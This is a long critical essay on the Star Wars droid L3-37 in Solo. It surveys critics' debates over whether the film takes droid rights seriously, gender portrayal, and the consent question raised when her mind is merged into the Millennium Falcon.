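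The scene moves on without comment on what Lando has said. Waller-Bridge told The Positive Mom that she thought he was the first human to treat L3-37 as an equal, and that the two respected each other while driving each other crazy. He may have made the remark just to show off to Han. *Lando's Luck*, a tie-in novel for children, takes a similar joke further. According to Wookieepedia, Lando jokingly threatens to fit L3-37 with a restraining bolt, and she refuses to fly for a week, stranding them both on Tatooine. In the film, his remark has no immediate consequences for him. The film returns to it after her death, when he loads those same maps into the ship's computer.

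### "Equal rights?"

During the flight, Lando gets up to leave the cockpit and asks L3-37 whether she needs anything. "Equal rights?" she says. He pauses, rolls his eyes and walks out.

Waller-Bridge came up with the retort herself, the writers said at a press event before the film opened. It works because Lando's offer is the kind that usually ends with a drink or a snack, and she asks for something he can't fetch. Viewers can laugh at her for bringing politics into everything or at Lando for having no answer. The exchange ends with him rolling his eyes, which favors his side, and the film doesn't return to the question of droid rights until Kessel.

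L3-37 confides to Qi'ra that Lando is in love with her, but that she doesn't feel the same way and they aren't compatible anyway. Qi'ra can barely keep from laughing. Most of the audience presumably laughs, because L3-37 sounds like someone who has badly misread a colleague. She also sounds a little sorry for him.

Nothing in the scene proves her wrong, though, and Lando's later behavior suggests she may have been at least partly right. When a guard shoots her on Kessel, he runs through gunfire to reach her. The film doesn't establish whether he loves her in the way she said or as a friend, but it shows that she matters more to him than a set of maps. The joke also makes her an unusual droid because she worries about letting her master down gently, whereas C-3PO worries that his master is displeased with him.

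### The bolt on Kessel

The Pyke Syndicate, a criminal organization, runs the mines with slave labor. Han and Chewbacca get inside by posing as slaves. L3-37 goes to the control room to help them reach the vault where the Pykes keep the coaxium.

A small droid wearing a restraining bolt gets in L3-37's way there. "Barbaric," she mutters, and pulls the bolt off. "Congratulations, you're liberated. Scoot." The droid beeps, apparently asking what to do now. In the Los Angeles Review of Books' version of the line, she says she doesn't know and suggests that it "free your brothers and sisters or something". She adds that she needs some space.

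The first joke is that L3-37, who has been screaming about liberation since she first appeared, is so casual when she finally frees somebody. The second is that the small droid she frees has no idea what to do with its freedom. People who defended real slavery said the same about slaves, so this joke could easily have turned nasty. It doesn't, because the droid takes her offhand advice literally, and within moments other droids are free as well. They smash the control room's consoles and release the other slaves in the mine, according to TV Tropes' *Solo*.

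Accounts of the revolt differ on who freed the prisoners. In Lucasfilm's databank entry, L3-37 spurs the revolution from a computer terminal and frees both the organic prisoners below and "the enslaved droids" above. In Wookieepedia's account, she frees several droids, who then rebel and free everyone else. The second version gives the droids more to do and better fits her parting advice. Either way, the organic prisoners owe their freedom to droids. R2-D2 cut the chain that held Leia to Jabba in *Return of the Jedi*, but here droids free a whole mine. Lucasfilm now calls droids "enslaved" on its own website without any argument, whereas Jonathan Last and Robert J. Sawyer had to argue that they were slaves.

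L3-37 is delighted by the uprising. She calls the other droids "compatriots" and tells them to follow her. "L3, what did you do?" Lando asks. "I found my true purpose, Lando. That's what I've done," she says. "I'm so glad we took this job!" The comedy comes from the contrast between her bliss and his horror, since he came for a quiet theft and is now in a battle. On the run back to the ship, she pumps her fist and shouts "Rebellion!", stretching the word out. The uprising also helps the thieves get away with the fuel by keeping the guards busy.

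Her happiness here differs from C-3PO's contentment in service. Nobody built her to start revolts, and she is useful to Lando as a navigator. This makes her a strong counterexample to the argument that droids want only what their makers designed them to want. But she discovers this purpose by accident, a minute or so after telling a freed droid to leave her alone.

### Chewbacca and the Wookiees

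Chewbacca has his own reason to fight on Kessel. Earlier in the film, Han, translating for him, says that the Empire enslaved the Wookiees and took them from their home planet. Chewbacca is looking for his tribe or his family, and Han isn't sure which word he used. "What's the difference?" Beckett asks. Chewbacca is himself a captive when Han meets him. Imperial soldiers are starving him in a muddy pit and throwing in prisoners for him to eat.

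In the mine, Chewbacca and Han are on their way to the coaxium, and the plan depends on speed. Then Chewbacca sees guards beating Wookiees in chains. He can't leave them, so he abandons the job, arms himself and goes to fight for his people.

Within the same few minutes, Chewbacca and L3-37, who are both co-pilots or soon will be, drop what they are supposed to be doing to free their own kind. But the filmmakers prepare the audience for the two rescues in opposite ways. Viewers know what Chewbacca has lost before he turns back, and they see the beatings that make him do it. Before L3-37 pulls off the bolt, viewers have watched Lando scold her, roll his eyes at her and joke about erasing her. The droids in the control room also look bored rather than tortured, which makes their bondage easier to find funny.

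Language also helps separate the scenes. Chewbacca only roars, so he has no punch line when he makes his choice, while L3-37 talks all the time, mostly in quips.

Chewbacca's half of the revolt, in which he rescues the Wookiees, is almost entirely serious, but it might have been sillier. In an earlier version of the script, an elephant-like work animal with an enormous drill over its face broke loose during the fighting and chased Han, Chewbacca and another Wookiee. Kasdan recalled it in SlashFilm as "an incredibly slow chase" with great banter, and regretted that the production cut it to save money.

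L3-37's carelessness still does more good than Chewbacca's courage, because the droids' revolt reaches every prisoner in the mine, while he fights for the Wookiees he can see. No organic prisoner in the film removes a droid's restraining bolt in return.

### The landing pad

The thieves reach the *Falcon* under heavy fire. Nearly all of them are aboard when a guard shoots L3-37. Lando runs back for her and is wounded. He tries to carry her to the ship, but her damaged body comes apart and he saves only the upper half.

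Star Wars films had regularly played a droid in pieces for laughs since Chewbacca's botched repair of C-3PO in 1980. Here the filmmakers play the same sight for grief. Lando holds what is left of L3-37 in his lap and wishes he had never taken the job, which she had been so glad about a few minutes earlier. She manages to answer him, but shuts down shortly after the ship leaves Kessel.

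## Does the film laugh at droid rights? The argument of 2018 to 2020

Many critics thought *Solo* was mediocre but liked L3-37, praising her politics as warmly as her jokes. A 2019 essay on the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, *L3-37 and the Droid Rights Charade*, quotes compliments from outlets such as the Detroit Free Press, Vulture and IndieWire, including "incandescent" and "revolutionary queen". The essayist thought these reviewers had been too easily pleased. She argued that the script lets a droid shout about freedom but never takes the subject seriously.

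### The case for a real revolutionary

Spencer Kornhaber opened his article in The Atlantic, in a passage that KOLUMN Magazine reprinted, by describing how people buy and sell droids, take them apart, talk over them and keep them out of bars. If droids resent any of this, he wrote, "we don't hear about it." L3-37 does voice her resentment, and Kornhaber suggested calling her Star Wars' "first woke bot", using the slang for people alert to social injustice. He admitted that the label made her sound like a gimmick for a 2018 blockbuster, but he thought she had "fascinating implications" for the whole series.

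The Playlist's *What Makes L3-37 The Secret Weapon Of 'Solo'* (2018) called L3-37 the most fully formed robot in Star Wars and the balance of power between her and Lando "downright revolutionary". It argued that earlier droids bicker and fuss but stay subservient, whereas L3-37 built herself and could leave Lando whenever she liked. However, the critic had learned about the self-building from Waller-Bridge at a press conference, and noted that nothing in the film implies it. In the film itself, Lando says he would have her memory wiped if he didn't need her maps. *Do droids deserve emancipation?* (2018), on the fan site Hypable, observed that L3-37 frees other droids but never really resists her own role, and wondered whether loyalty or programming held her back.

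Natalie Zutter gave a more practical defense in Reactor's *I Wish Solo's Female Characters Could Find Better Escape Routes* (2018). She conceded that until Kessel, L3-37 is "all talk and no results". But L3-37 is making speeches to droids who will forget them at their next tune-up. She can campaign for droid rights partly because nobody has wiped her own memory. If Zutter is right, L3-37's failure at the cage fight shows how hard it is to organize droids whose owners can erase what they have heard, not that her cause is silly. On Kessel, L3-37 starts by removing restraining bolts instead of making speeches, and Zutter calls the result a "beautiful chain reaction" of droids freeing droids.

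The small droid who asks what to do with its freedom can support the same reading. Gizmodo Australia accepts that the filmmakers meant the question to be funny, but sees it as a sign of how unusual L3-37's thinking is. Other droids have had no reason to plan for a life without orders.

The film scholar Chinami Akao proposed a different target for the satire in *『ハン・ソロ』で進化した『スター・ウォーズ』のマイノリティ・キャラクター（２）* (2020), a Japanese study of the droids and women in the films. Akao suggested that L3-37 may be a parody of R2-D2 and C-3PO, aimed at males who put up with discrimination and never protest. The cage fight offers some support for this reading, because L3-37 tells the fighters that they have been "neurowashed" and orders them to "Exercise some free will!" The order is funny because it contradicts itself, but it also applies to C-3PO as the films have portrayed him since 1977.

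Akao also wondered whether the filmmakers meant the Kessel revolt to explain why later droids are so docile, because frightened owners would have tightened control over their droids. The idea is ingenious, but C-3PO was already docile in the prequels, years before the revolt.

### Explicit treatment and serious treatment

Gavia Baker-Whitelaw expected to love L3-37 but was disappointed. In her Daily Dot review, she praised Waller-Bridge's "delightfully offbeat" performance but found the dialogue one-note, because nearly every line was an angry remark about droid rights and many were meant as jokes. She called the character "a wasted opportunity" and thought L3-37 should have been the film's main link to the politics of Star Wars, which is about people trying to survive, physically and morally, under an oppressive regime.

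Emmet Asher-Perrin, who had put droids first in a 2013 list of Star Wars horrors, reviewed the film for Tor.com in *Solo: A Star Wars Story is Charming If a Bit Lazy* (2018). Asher-Perrin complained that Star Wars, though long frank about slavery and suffering, "hops over the consequences" with jokes and heroics, and that *Solo* contains real pain it is "too frightened to address".

The Los Angeles Review of Books essayist argued that so many critics missed this because they confused an explicit treatment of droid rights with a serious one. The film is explicit because L3-37 constantly names her cause. To treat it seriously, the writers would also have to show what the rights are and why droids need to demand them. The essayist compared L3-37's slogans to a selfie in a T-shirt that says "FEMINIST", which announces a position without explaining it.

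She found further evidence in L3-37's inconsistent behavior. At the lodge, L3-37 screams herself hoarse trying to free the fighters. On Kessel, when she finally frees a droid, she makes a quip and sends it away. The essayist couldn't believe in both scenes and suspected that the writers had gone for the available joke each time. She also argued that the revolt is only a distraction that saves Han and Lando, not an attempt at political change.

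That is true of the plot, but it's unfair to L3-37, who declares that she has found her true purpose. Akao thought she looked ready to stay at the mine and fight until every droid was free. The change of tone between the lodge and Kessel is harder to defend. Plenty of real campaigners are better at making speeches than at looking after the people they have helped, so the inconsistency could be sharp character writing. But the film does little to develop that idea, and a guard shoots L3-37 before she has to deal with the results of anything she has started.

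The essayist's last objection was that audiences already know how the struggle ends. Droids are as unfree as ever in the 1977 film, which is set later. But knowing the outcome can't by itself make L3-37's cause a joke, since audiences also knew that Anakin would become Darth Vader, and the three films Lucas made about it are mostly solemn.

*Solo* still deserves some credit for making the case against droid ownership explicit. Before it, critics had to infer that case from whimpers, restraining bolts and C-3PO's fear of deactivation. Nautilus' *The Intelligent Life of Droids* describes the thrill of hearing a character finally say that droids are sentient, which its writer had thought obvious for years, and mild annoyance that it had taken so long.

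### A female droid

Jonathan Kasdan told *Entertainment Weekly* that the writers "definitely wanted it to be a female" and thought it was "more than time for that," according to Club Jade's *Solo's L3-37 is a completely different kind of droid*. The Los Angeles Review of Books essayist calls L3-37 the first female-voiced droid in Star Wars, overlooking the droid waitress in *Attack of the Clones*. L3-37 is, however, the first with a leading role. The essayist argues that the writers relied on her sex for many of their laughs.

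Her best example is Lando's remark about the memory wipe. Without the science fiction, the scene shows a man telling another man that he would get rid of a nagging woman if she weren't so useful. He then insults her looks, and she scolds him by his full name. The essayist asked what was revolutionary, or even original, about this old comic routine about couples. She made a similar point about Qi'ra's struggle not to laugh when L3-37 says that Lando loves her. If the scene is only a joke, its punch line is that a robot "thought she was worthy of love and equality", a version of the stock joke about women who imagine romances.

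The reviewers' vocabulary partly supports her. She noticed that critics kept calling L3-37 "feisty" and writing about her "sass", words that make an angry woman sound manageable. The Playlist's critic introduces L3-37 as a "sentient, sassy droid" just before arguing that she is revolutionary. Capitalism Magazine's *‘Solo’ Taps ‘Star Wars’ Ethos* (2018) dismisses her as a "sassy, pointless droid that adds nothing". It is hard to imagine either critic calling a male revolutionary "sassy".

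The essayist also thought that the filmmakers had sexualized L3-37, citing her physique and the joke about finding her switch, and that reviewers had followed their lead. Kornhaber remarked on her "noticeable hips", and David Ehrlich of IndieWire compared her height to that of a jacked-up car. The roboticist Robin Murphy disagreed. In a 2018 review on her site Robotics Through Science Fiction, she wrote that the film got little right about robotics beyond showing that a robot can have a female voice "and not be a sexbot". The essayist and Murphy could both be right, because L3-37 makes a few dirty jokes but doesn't exist to please anyone. In Bustle's *There's A Feminist Droid In 'Solo' & You're Gonna Be Totally Obsessed*, Olivia Truffaut-Wong welcomed her as the feminist droid viewers had been waiting for.

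L3-37's death added to the dispute, since few of the film's other women fare well. Val, a thief played by the Black British actress Thandie Newton, blows herself up during a failed robbery in the first half hour. Asher-Perrin pointed out that Newton's part was the largest a Black woman had had in a Star Wars film. Qi'ra effectively belongs to a crime lord, and Zutter compared his hand on the back of her neck to a restraining bolt. A critic at Mediaversity Reviews complained that L3-37 dies to serve Lando's story, "because every man needs a woman to die so they can access their emotions".

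Comics fans call this "fridging", after a superhero story in which the hero finds his murdered girlfriend in a refrigerator. Punch Drunk Critics' *‘Solo’ And The Ridiculous Outrage Over L3-37* rejects the label. The article mostly defends what happens after L3-37's death, when her companions load her mind into the *Falcon*, but it also argues that she was never helpless and died fighting for something she believed in. That separates her from the murdered girlfriend, who has no cause of her own, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint, which is about how the writers use her death. After she dies, the film shows Lando's grief and then Han's chance to fly the ship, and nobody takes up her cause.

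### Hermione and the house-elves

Four days after the film opened, the Hypable writer said L3-37's scenes were an uncomfortable reminder of Harry Potter. In J. K. Rowling's novels, wizarding families own house-elves, small intelligent servants who go free only if their master gives them clothes. Most wizards say serving is in the elves' nature and freedom would harm them. In the fourth book, Harry's friend Hermione starts a campaign for the elves and gives it the unfortunate acronym S.P.E.W.

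The Los Angeles Review of Books essayist developed the comparison in detail. Harry is embarrassed by Hermione's campaign, and readers laugh at it along with his friend Ron. But readers already have reasons to suspect that Hermione is right. She is the cleverest of the three, and two books earlier readers met Dobby, an elf whose master beats him and who slams his own fingers in an oven door as punishment. Rowling has "set us up", the essayist wrote, by letting readers enjoy Ron's mockery while they know things that make it shameful. When Dobby later dies, she treats his death with full seriousness.

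For a moment, the essayist thought *Solo* was going to do the same. Qi'ra laughs at L3-37, and so does the audience. When L3-37 later lies dying in Lando's arms, viewers might feel ashamed of having laughed. But Lando "sheds a tear or two and moves on", and the film never makes viewers reckon with their laughter.

She is too hard on Lando, who risks his life to reach L3-37. *Friendship, Love, and Sex with Droids in Solo*, a chapter in the 2023 anthology *Star Wars and Philosophy Strikes Back*, argues that the pair show all the hallmarks of love. If so, L3-37 was right about Lando's feelings for her, though Qi'ra laughed at the idea. But his grief doesn't vindicate what L3-37 says about droids, because he mourns one droid he loved and never reconsiders the eye roll or the joke about wiping her memory.

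Rowling's example has flaws too. The essayist found it rather problematic that Dobby, once free, goes on serving Harry loyally until doing so kills him. The elves as a whole never win their freedom in the novels, and near the end of the last one Harry wonders whether his own elf might bring him a sandwich. But Rowling had seven books in which to get readers to stop laughing at Hermione's cause, while *Solo* lasts about two hours and L3-37, its equivalent of Hermione, dies well before the end.

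The film could have relied on Star Wars fans' memories of R2-D2 whimpering in the Jawas' hold and a power droid screaming in Jabba's dungeon, scenes much like Dobby's. The Hypable writer made the connection without help from the script. The writer laughed at first, then began to wonder whether R2-D2, C-3PO and BB-8 were slaves, and found every later remark about equal rights "profoundly uncomfortable". If L3-37 is right, the writer reasoned, the people who humor her as long as she does her job are appalling.

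### Who is the joke on?

The filmmakers wanted L3-37 to be funny but also to mean what she said, and their comments don't suggest that they set out to ridicule her cause. She began as a joke about the cantina, but in an interview that Pop Culture Detective quotes, Waller-Bridge also described "a sort of rage that's fueled by injustice". At a press event that Kristin Baver (2018) covered in *Meet the Crew*, Waller-Bridge called L3-37 a revolutionary with an agenda "bigger than the sum of her parts". Jonathan Kasdan said at the same event that L3-37's "Equal rights?" retort was totally true to the character.

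A film can still have an effect its makers didn't intend. Waller-Bridge wrote "Equal rights?" as a sharp answer to a careless offer, but the scene ends on Lando's eye roll, which invites viewers to share his weariness. Akao took the line entirely seriously, as a worker asking for recognition when her boss has offered only thanks, and the words support that reading. Pop Culture Detective saw the exchange as an instruction to sigh along with Lando, which fits the scene's timing.

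One defense of the film is that it can make fun of an activist without saying that droids should stay in bondage. L3-37 is vain about her cause, lectures strangers and loses interest in a freed droid within seconds. Monty Python's *Life of Brian* (1979) similarly mocks squabbling rebels against Rome, and viewers don't take it as a defense of Roman rule. The jokes in *Solo* are mostly about L3-37's manner, and no character gives a reason for thinking she is wrong. The fight promoter threatens to switch her off, Lando changes the subject, and Qi'ra tries to keep a straight face.

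The defense would be stronger if anyone else in the film believed in droid rights. Writers with several rebels can make one ridiculous and let another speak for the cause. L3-37 is the droids' only advocate, so viewers who find her absurd hear the case from no one else. And if the other characters never argue with her, nobody has to take her arguments seriously.

The filmmakers treat *Solo*'s other rebel leader, Enfys Nest, quite differently. She is a masked raider who turns out to be a young woman fighting the crime syndicates that have brutalized her people. At the end, Han gives her the stolen fuel from Kessel. In the dialogue that Akao transcribes, she tells him it is "the blood that brings life to something new", and when Han asks what, she answers, "A rebellion." L3-37's shout of "Rebellion!" on Kessel is a gag, but Enfys's quiet use of the word is the moral climax of the film. Enfys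 wouldn't have the fuel without the revolt that L3-37 started, though nobody in the scene mentions the droids.

The filmmakers also cut L3-37's protest short. Akao notes that she is shot just after shouting "No more subjugation!" This can be read generously as her dying for her beliefs while declaring them, but a less generous viewer might notice how often people in these films silence a talkative droid, as Leia does with C-3PO.

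### Pop Culture Detective's charge

In 2020, Pop Culture Detective extended the complaint from L3-37 to the whole series. Its video essay *The Tragedy of Droids in Star Wars* argues that the saga's jokes about droid suffering work only if viewers accept droids as a servant class "who aren't truly alive." Once viewers see droids as sentient, the jokes feel cruel. L3-37 is the clearest case, because the writers expect viewers to find her activism absurd and overdramatic "because it's coming from a droid." The essay adds that Hollywood generally portrays social justice activists this way.

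This goes too far as a rule about comedy. Audiences often laugh at living people in distress, such as Laurel and Hardy struggling with a piano, without concluding that they have no feelings. Many of the droid jokes even depend on the droids having feelings. When C-3PO wonders whether Luke gave him away because of his work, the scene is funny because he is hurt.

But the argument does hold for jokes about what owners may do. If Han told Lando that he would have Chewbacca's memory erased were the Wookiee not so good with engines, the line would make Han a monster, however charmingly he said it. Lando can make that joke about L3-37 and stay lovable because the audience has accepted, at least for the moment, that a captain may reasonably delete a droid's mind.

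Pop Culture Detective also accused the saga's writers of borrowing slavery to give their galaxy "gritty, seedy texture" without dealing with the history behind it. The essay argues that nobody can put slavery in a story without invoking its racist past, even if the slaves are robots, and that removing race turns slavery into a fantasy audiences can enjoy in comfort. It points to Janelle Monáe's albums *Metropolis* and *The ArchAndroid* as a better use of the same material. They belong to a tradition of science fiction that uses enslaved machines to make political points about real oppression.

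Slavery hasn't always been racial, as the Roman and Ottoman comparisons from the earlier debate show, so a story about it needn't be about race. But *Solo* borrows the language of American abolition and civil rights. The phrases "equal rights", "our kind" and "free your brothers and sisters" are much of what makes L3-37 recognizable as an activist. Jonathan Last had at least spelled out his parallels with American slavery, whereas the film borrows only the vocabulary.

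The casting makes this odder, because Donald Glover, a Black actor, plays Lando and has the lines about wiping the memory of a companion who wants equal rights. Neither Pop Culture Detective nor the film remarks on it. Screenwriters who had thought about where the slogans came from could have explored Lando's position, or at least given him a moment of unease.

Akao, however, doubted that the filmmakers had removed race. She counted L3-37 and Val as "non-white" characters who die partway through to raise the tension, and noted that of the film's three couples, only the white one, Han and Qi'ra, survives intact. She also wondered whether the filmmakers gave L3-37, Val and Enfys British accents to avoid stereotypes about Black Americans. Counting a robot as non-white is unconvincing, particularly one voiced by Waller-Bridge. The pattern of deaths is real, but with only three couples it may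 be a coincidence.

As a remedy, Pop Culture Detective proposes that the heroes take up the droids' struggle. Droids could join the rebels as equal partners in a fight for everyone's liberation, rather than because rebels make kinder owners. The essay argues that audiences are already emotionally prepared for this, since they care about droids and are on their side.

### What audiences made of it

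Nobody seems to have surveyed viewers about L3-37, so the claims about her audience rest on individual reactions. SlashFilm's *How L3-37 Makes Us Reinterpret A Classic 'Star Wars' Moment* calls her one of the film's favorite characters with audiences, but gives no figures. Even a poll showing that people loved her wouldn't tell us whether they had come to think droids deserved rights, because they might just have enjoyed the jokes.

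The best reply to L3-37's critics is that comedy can get a serious idea past people who would resist a sermon. In 150 Word Reviews' *1 Long Essay*, an admirer of the film describes the droid rebellion as "played for laughs and also subversive". Viewers who came for a heist would probably have groaned at a solemn speech about droid emancipation, but L3-37's jokes kept them listening while she told them that droids are sentient and that restraining bolts are barbaric. Punch Drunk Critics thought her humor didn't fully fit the film's tone, but called her an important and "very progressive" addition at a time when such a character risked a backlash from fans.

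It seems to have worked on some people. The Hypable writer's amusement turned into doubt about the whole saga. Within a week of the film's release, The Washington Post ran a review whose headline, *‘Solo’ gets one thing right* (2018), goes on to say that the droids in Star Wars "are basically slaves". Jonathan Last had needed a long, mischievous essay to make that case in 2015. But people who write about films for a living are more likely than most to think about a joke afterward. A reviewer at The Stranger thought that a robot-rights activist was "sorta heavy for Star Wars" and compared the film's tone to "a detuned piano", yet still had a good time.

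Capitalism Magazine's review is the most useful test because the reviewer was on guard against this kind of message. The review praises *Solo* for putting storytelling ahead of the "lefty propaganda" it finds in *The Last Jedi* (2017), the previous film in the series. L3-37 spends much of her time on screen demanding equal rights and starts a slave revolt, yet the reviewer calls her pointless and complains that she bogs Lando down. This suggests that her message made no impression even on a wary viewer.

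## L3-37 in the Millennium Falcon: rescue or captivity?

When L3-37 shuts down in Lando's lap, the thieves are carrying unstable stolen fuel, Imperial ships are chasing them, and their way out leads through the Maelstrom, a storm in space full of drifting masses as big as planets. Only L3-37 had the charts for it. At the crew's suggestion, Lando takes the neural core out of her head and connects it to the *Falcon*'s computer, according to Wookieepedia. The computer finds a route and Han flies it.

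Jonathan Kasdan writes in his notes on the film, reproduced by SlashFilm, that the moment that works best is Han's first jump into the *Falcon*'s pilot's seat. Pop Culture Detective complains that this moment cuts off Lando's mourning, and that the writers killed L3-37 partly to free the seat.

At the end of the film, Han wins the ship from Lando at cards, and whatever remains of L3-37 goes with it.

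### Maps or a mind?

The film never makes clear what Lando uploads to the Falcon's computer. According to Lucasfilm's databank, he uploads L3-37's knowledge of maps and star systems, and this allows her "to live on in a new form." If he saved only the maps, she died leaving Kessel, and her friends used them as a crew might use a dead navigator's notebooks. If he saved her mind, she is alive inside a machine that other people own.

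Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Let's Talk About SOLO's Darkest, Most Disturbing Twist* (2018) allows that the Falcon's computer may have received only L3-37's navigation routines, but finds evidence against this in Lando's dialogue. He says that she is part of the ship now and talks about her making decisions there. That is suggestive, but Lando is grieving, and bereaved people often talk this way about the dead.

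Lucasfilm soon sided with the view that L3-37's mind, and not just her star charts, survives in the *Falcon*. In *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980), C-3PO plugs into the ship to find out what is wrong with its engine and tells Han that he doesn't know where it learned to communicate, "but it has the most peculiar dialect." For 38 years the line was a small joke about a battered ship and a snobbish translator. On May 31, 2018, days after *Solo* opened, the official Star Wars Twitter account spelled the ship's name "MilL3nnium Falcon". Gizmodo Australia and The Daily Dot, which described the post as a graphic with C-3PO's line on it, both took it as confirmation that he had been talking to L3-37. That reading implies a mind, since star charts alone wouldn't have a dialect. A passage quoted by Inverse had already given the ship three quarrelsome droid brains and a fondness for "both romantic gossip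 and dirty jokes", which sounds a lot like her.

Pop Culture Detective says the writers gave L3-37 this fate only to call back to C-3PO's line, but they also used it to get the heroes through the Maelstrom and to help explain Han's boast in the 1977 film that the *Falcon* made the Kessel Run in less than twelve parsecs, which measure distance rather than time. Wookieepedia reports that in early drafts L3-37 had built the ship's navigation computer into her own body, whereas in the finished film the ship absorbs her. All these reasons concern Han and his ship, not what L3-37 would want.

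### "Voiceless and enslaved"

Birth.Movies.Death. asks readers to imagine being a droid with limbs, senses and a drive to do right by herself and her friends, then dying and waking up inside a spaceship's computer with one job to do. It compares L3-37 to the mother in an episode of *Black Mirror* whose mind ends up in a toy monkey. On this account, L3-37 can communicate only through the navigation screen and will stay in the computer for as long as the ship lasts.

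The article then rereads the older films with her in mind. When the computer suggests Lando's planet as a hiding place in *The Empire Strikes Back*, she may be trying to get back to him. When the ship fails to start, she may be disobeying Han, and his repairs become torture. By *The Force Awakens*, the *Falcon* has spent years in a junkyard, which the article calls "a fine way for a droid to lose her mind." Much of this is playful, and it assumes that she feels hull damage as pain, which nothing in *Solo* suggests.

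The main complaint is that *Solo* invites the audience to cheer as droids throw off their restraining bolts, then turns the droid who freed them into equipment. Birth.Movies.Death. concludes that the film ultimately agrees with the man who runs the droid fights. It also dislikes how the upload changes the old habit of calling the ship "she", since the *Falcon* now really is female and can't say what she wants. Pop Culture Detective finds it hard to imagine a more insulting end for someone who had spent her life fighting for self-determination.

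### The *Falcon* makes its case

Mur Lafferty's novelization of the film came out on September 4, 2018. A few weeks earlier, *How the Solo: A Star Wars Story Novel Expands on the Film* (2018), by Lucasfilm fiction editor Jennifer Heddle, printed the scene in which L3-37 wakes up. Heddle wrote that the scene shows the droid's mind "accepting its new existence".

L3-37 wakes in the middle of a thought about how much Lando needs her and finds that she has no head. She can see into every room through the ship's cameras and hear sweat dripping from Lando's face. The *Falcon*, which speaks of itself as "we", tells her that everyone needs her. She asks for a new body so she can return to the co-pilot's seat.

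The *Falcon* tells L3-37 that she can die as the liberator of the droids on Kessel, or join the ship and save everyone aboard. "And be a slave inside a ship forever? No thank you," she answers. The *Falcon* insists that being a ship isn't so bad. L3-37 objects that a ship goes exactly where its pilot tells it, and the *Falcon* replies that she did the same as a co-pilot. She says that was different because she could leave whenever she liked. "But you never did," the *Falcon* answers. It warns her that she, Lando and everyone else aboard will die if she refuses. Then she notices that the reboot is almost finished.

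"You tricked me," L3-37 tells the *Falcon*. The *Falcon* replies that the two of them couldn't have joined without her consent, and that she made her decision a while ago but couldn't admit it. The scene ends with a new being that is neither just the *Falcon* nor just L3-37.

Readers disagreed about whether this was good news. In *Does L3-37 Dream Of Electric Sheep?* (2018), a post on the fan site TheForce.net, Steve found it brilliant. SlashFilm's *'Solo' Novelization Reveals What Happened To L3* said it might reassure worried fans or make things worse. Kate Gardner was sure it made things worse. In The Mary Sue's *The Way the Solo Novel Treats Female Droid L3-37 Is Horrifying* (2018), she wrote that the *Falcon* threatens L3-37 with oblivion and her closest friend with death, then tells her that she wanted this all along. She added that L3-37 will soon belong to Han, who had no respect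 for her when she was alive.

### Is that consent?

The *Falcon*'s warning isn't quite a threat, because the ship didn't send the Imperial fighters and is telling the truth about the danger. People can make real choices even when the alternative is death. A climber trapped under a rock who lets a surgeon take off his leg has agreed to it, however much he hates the idea.

Heddle's article also describes a scene from the novel that involves a true threat. Qi'ra has killed a guard while trying to escape from Dryden Vos, the crime lord who bought her. Vos tells her that she will never be free and must stay with him or die. He then points out how much better she lives now and offers her work. No one would say that Qi'ra consents to slavery by staying, because Vos himself would kill her if she refused. The *Falcon* makes a rather similar speech to L3-37, but it would not be the one to kill her.

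The comparison with a trapped climber fails because the climber consents, while L3-37 refuses, never takes it back, and is still arguing as the reboot continues. The *Falcon* argues that she must have agreed because the merger couldn't have happened otherwise, but that won't persuade anyone who doubts the *Falcon*. It also points out that she never left Lando, but she has just explained why that doesn't count, since staying in a job for years isn't the same as agreeing to one she can never quit.

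The kindest reading is that the *Falcon* knows L3-37 better than she knows herself. It shares her mind by then, and people sometimes make a decision well before they admit it. Lafferty seems to want readers to accept this reading. But only L3-37 could contradict the *Falcon*, and by the end of the scene she is part of it. The *Falcon* also has a stake in her answer, since it will be destroyed if she refuses.

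Lafferty suggested a better reason in Steve (2018), *An Interview With Solo: A Star Wars Story Novel Writer Mur Lafferty*. It was important to her that L3-37 give her life for another droid, the *Falcon*, and not just be "used to save humans in their time of need", which L3-37 would have hated. This fits the character well, but L3-37 doesn't mention it in her argument with the ship, where the *Falcon* chiefly invokes Lando and the others on board. "Give her life" is also an odd way to describe the option that is supposed to keep her alive.

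### Can the book repair the film?

Lafferty told the same interviewer that Lucasfilm had given her no information about the *Falcon*'s mind and that she made up the conversation. She worked from the script and saw the film only a couple of days before she handed in the book, so the scene doesn't show what the filmmakers intended. Under Lucasfilm's 2014 policy, it is still part of the official story, in which the ship did ask L3-37.

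Only the *Falcon* gave L3-37 a choice, and Lando had no idea that it would when he took out her core. He could defend his decision as an emergency measure, since doctors also operate on unconscious patients without permission. But doctors have to go by what the patient would probably have wanted, and L3-37 was unusually well known for her opposition to droid servitude.

Wookieepedia recounts a tie-in story set at the lodge where L3-37 protests against the droid fights. Someone has wired the mind of a protocol droid, SV-38P, into the bar so that it can translate for the bartender. L3-37 objects that SV-38P is a person, not a piece of furniture. The bartender lets her sit at the end of the bar to keep the droid company, and she keeps bringing spare parts so that somebody can eventually rebuild it. Her own case in the Falcon is very similar, and in the novelization she too asks to be rebuilt.

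L3-37 might well have agreed to spend a few hours in the Falcon's computer to save Lando's life, but she seems much less likely to have agreed to stay there afterward. Nobody in the film talks about building her a body once the fuel is delivered and the danger is over, and the novelization's argument about consent doesn't apply to that omission.

Kasdan hasn't settled the matter. In his notes he called L3-37 divisive and recommended two articles with differing points of view, Spencer Kornhaber's admiring one and Gardner's attack on the novelization, but he didn't say whether he agreed with Gardner. In The Mary Sue's *Sorry Jon Kasdan, but We Still Don't Buy Val's Treatment in Solo* (2018), Gardner thanked him for reading a piece that was "not the kindest towards his decisions".

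### Earlier adventures

Most of the stories that give L3-37 her body back are set before she loses it. Daniel José Older's novel *Last Shot*, published in April 2018, a month before the film, moves among three periods. *Lando and L3-37 Get to Work in This Last Shot Excerpt* (2018), on the official site, places Lando's part of the novel in the days when he owned the *Falcon*. Justina Ireland's *Lando's Luck*, published that October according to Penguin Random House's website, also has the pair flying together.

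*Last Shot* covers droid liberation most fully. Its villain, the surgeon Fyzen Gor, believes machines are superior to flesh and grafts his victims' limbs onto his droids. He has built a transmitter that will order droids across the galaxy to kill organics. According to Star Wars Archivum's *Last Shot*, L3-37 secretly reprograms it to spread an antivirus, and her code also sets up the beginnings of an "Elthree Assault Team" to hunt down the device. TV Tropes notes that Gor considers his plan liberation, and that Han and Lando both see the hypocrisy of freeing droids by forcing orders on them. L3-37's method is better because it protects droids from a command that would take away their choice.

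### The Millennium Collective

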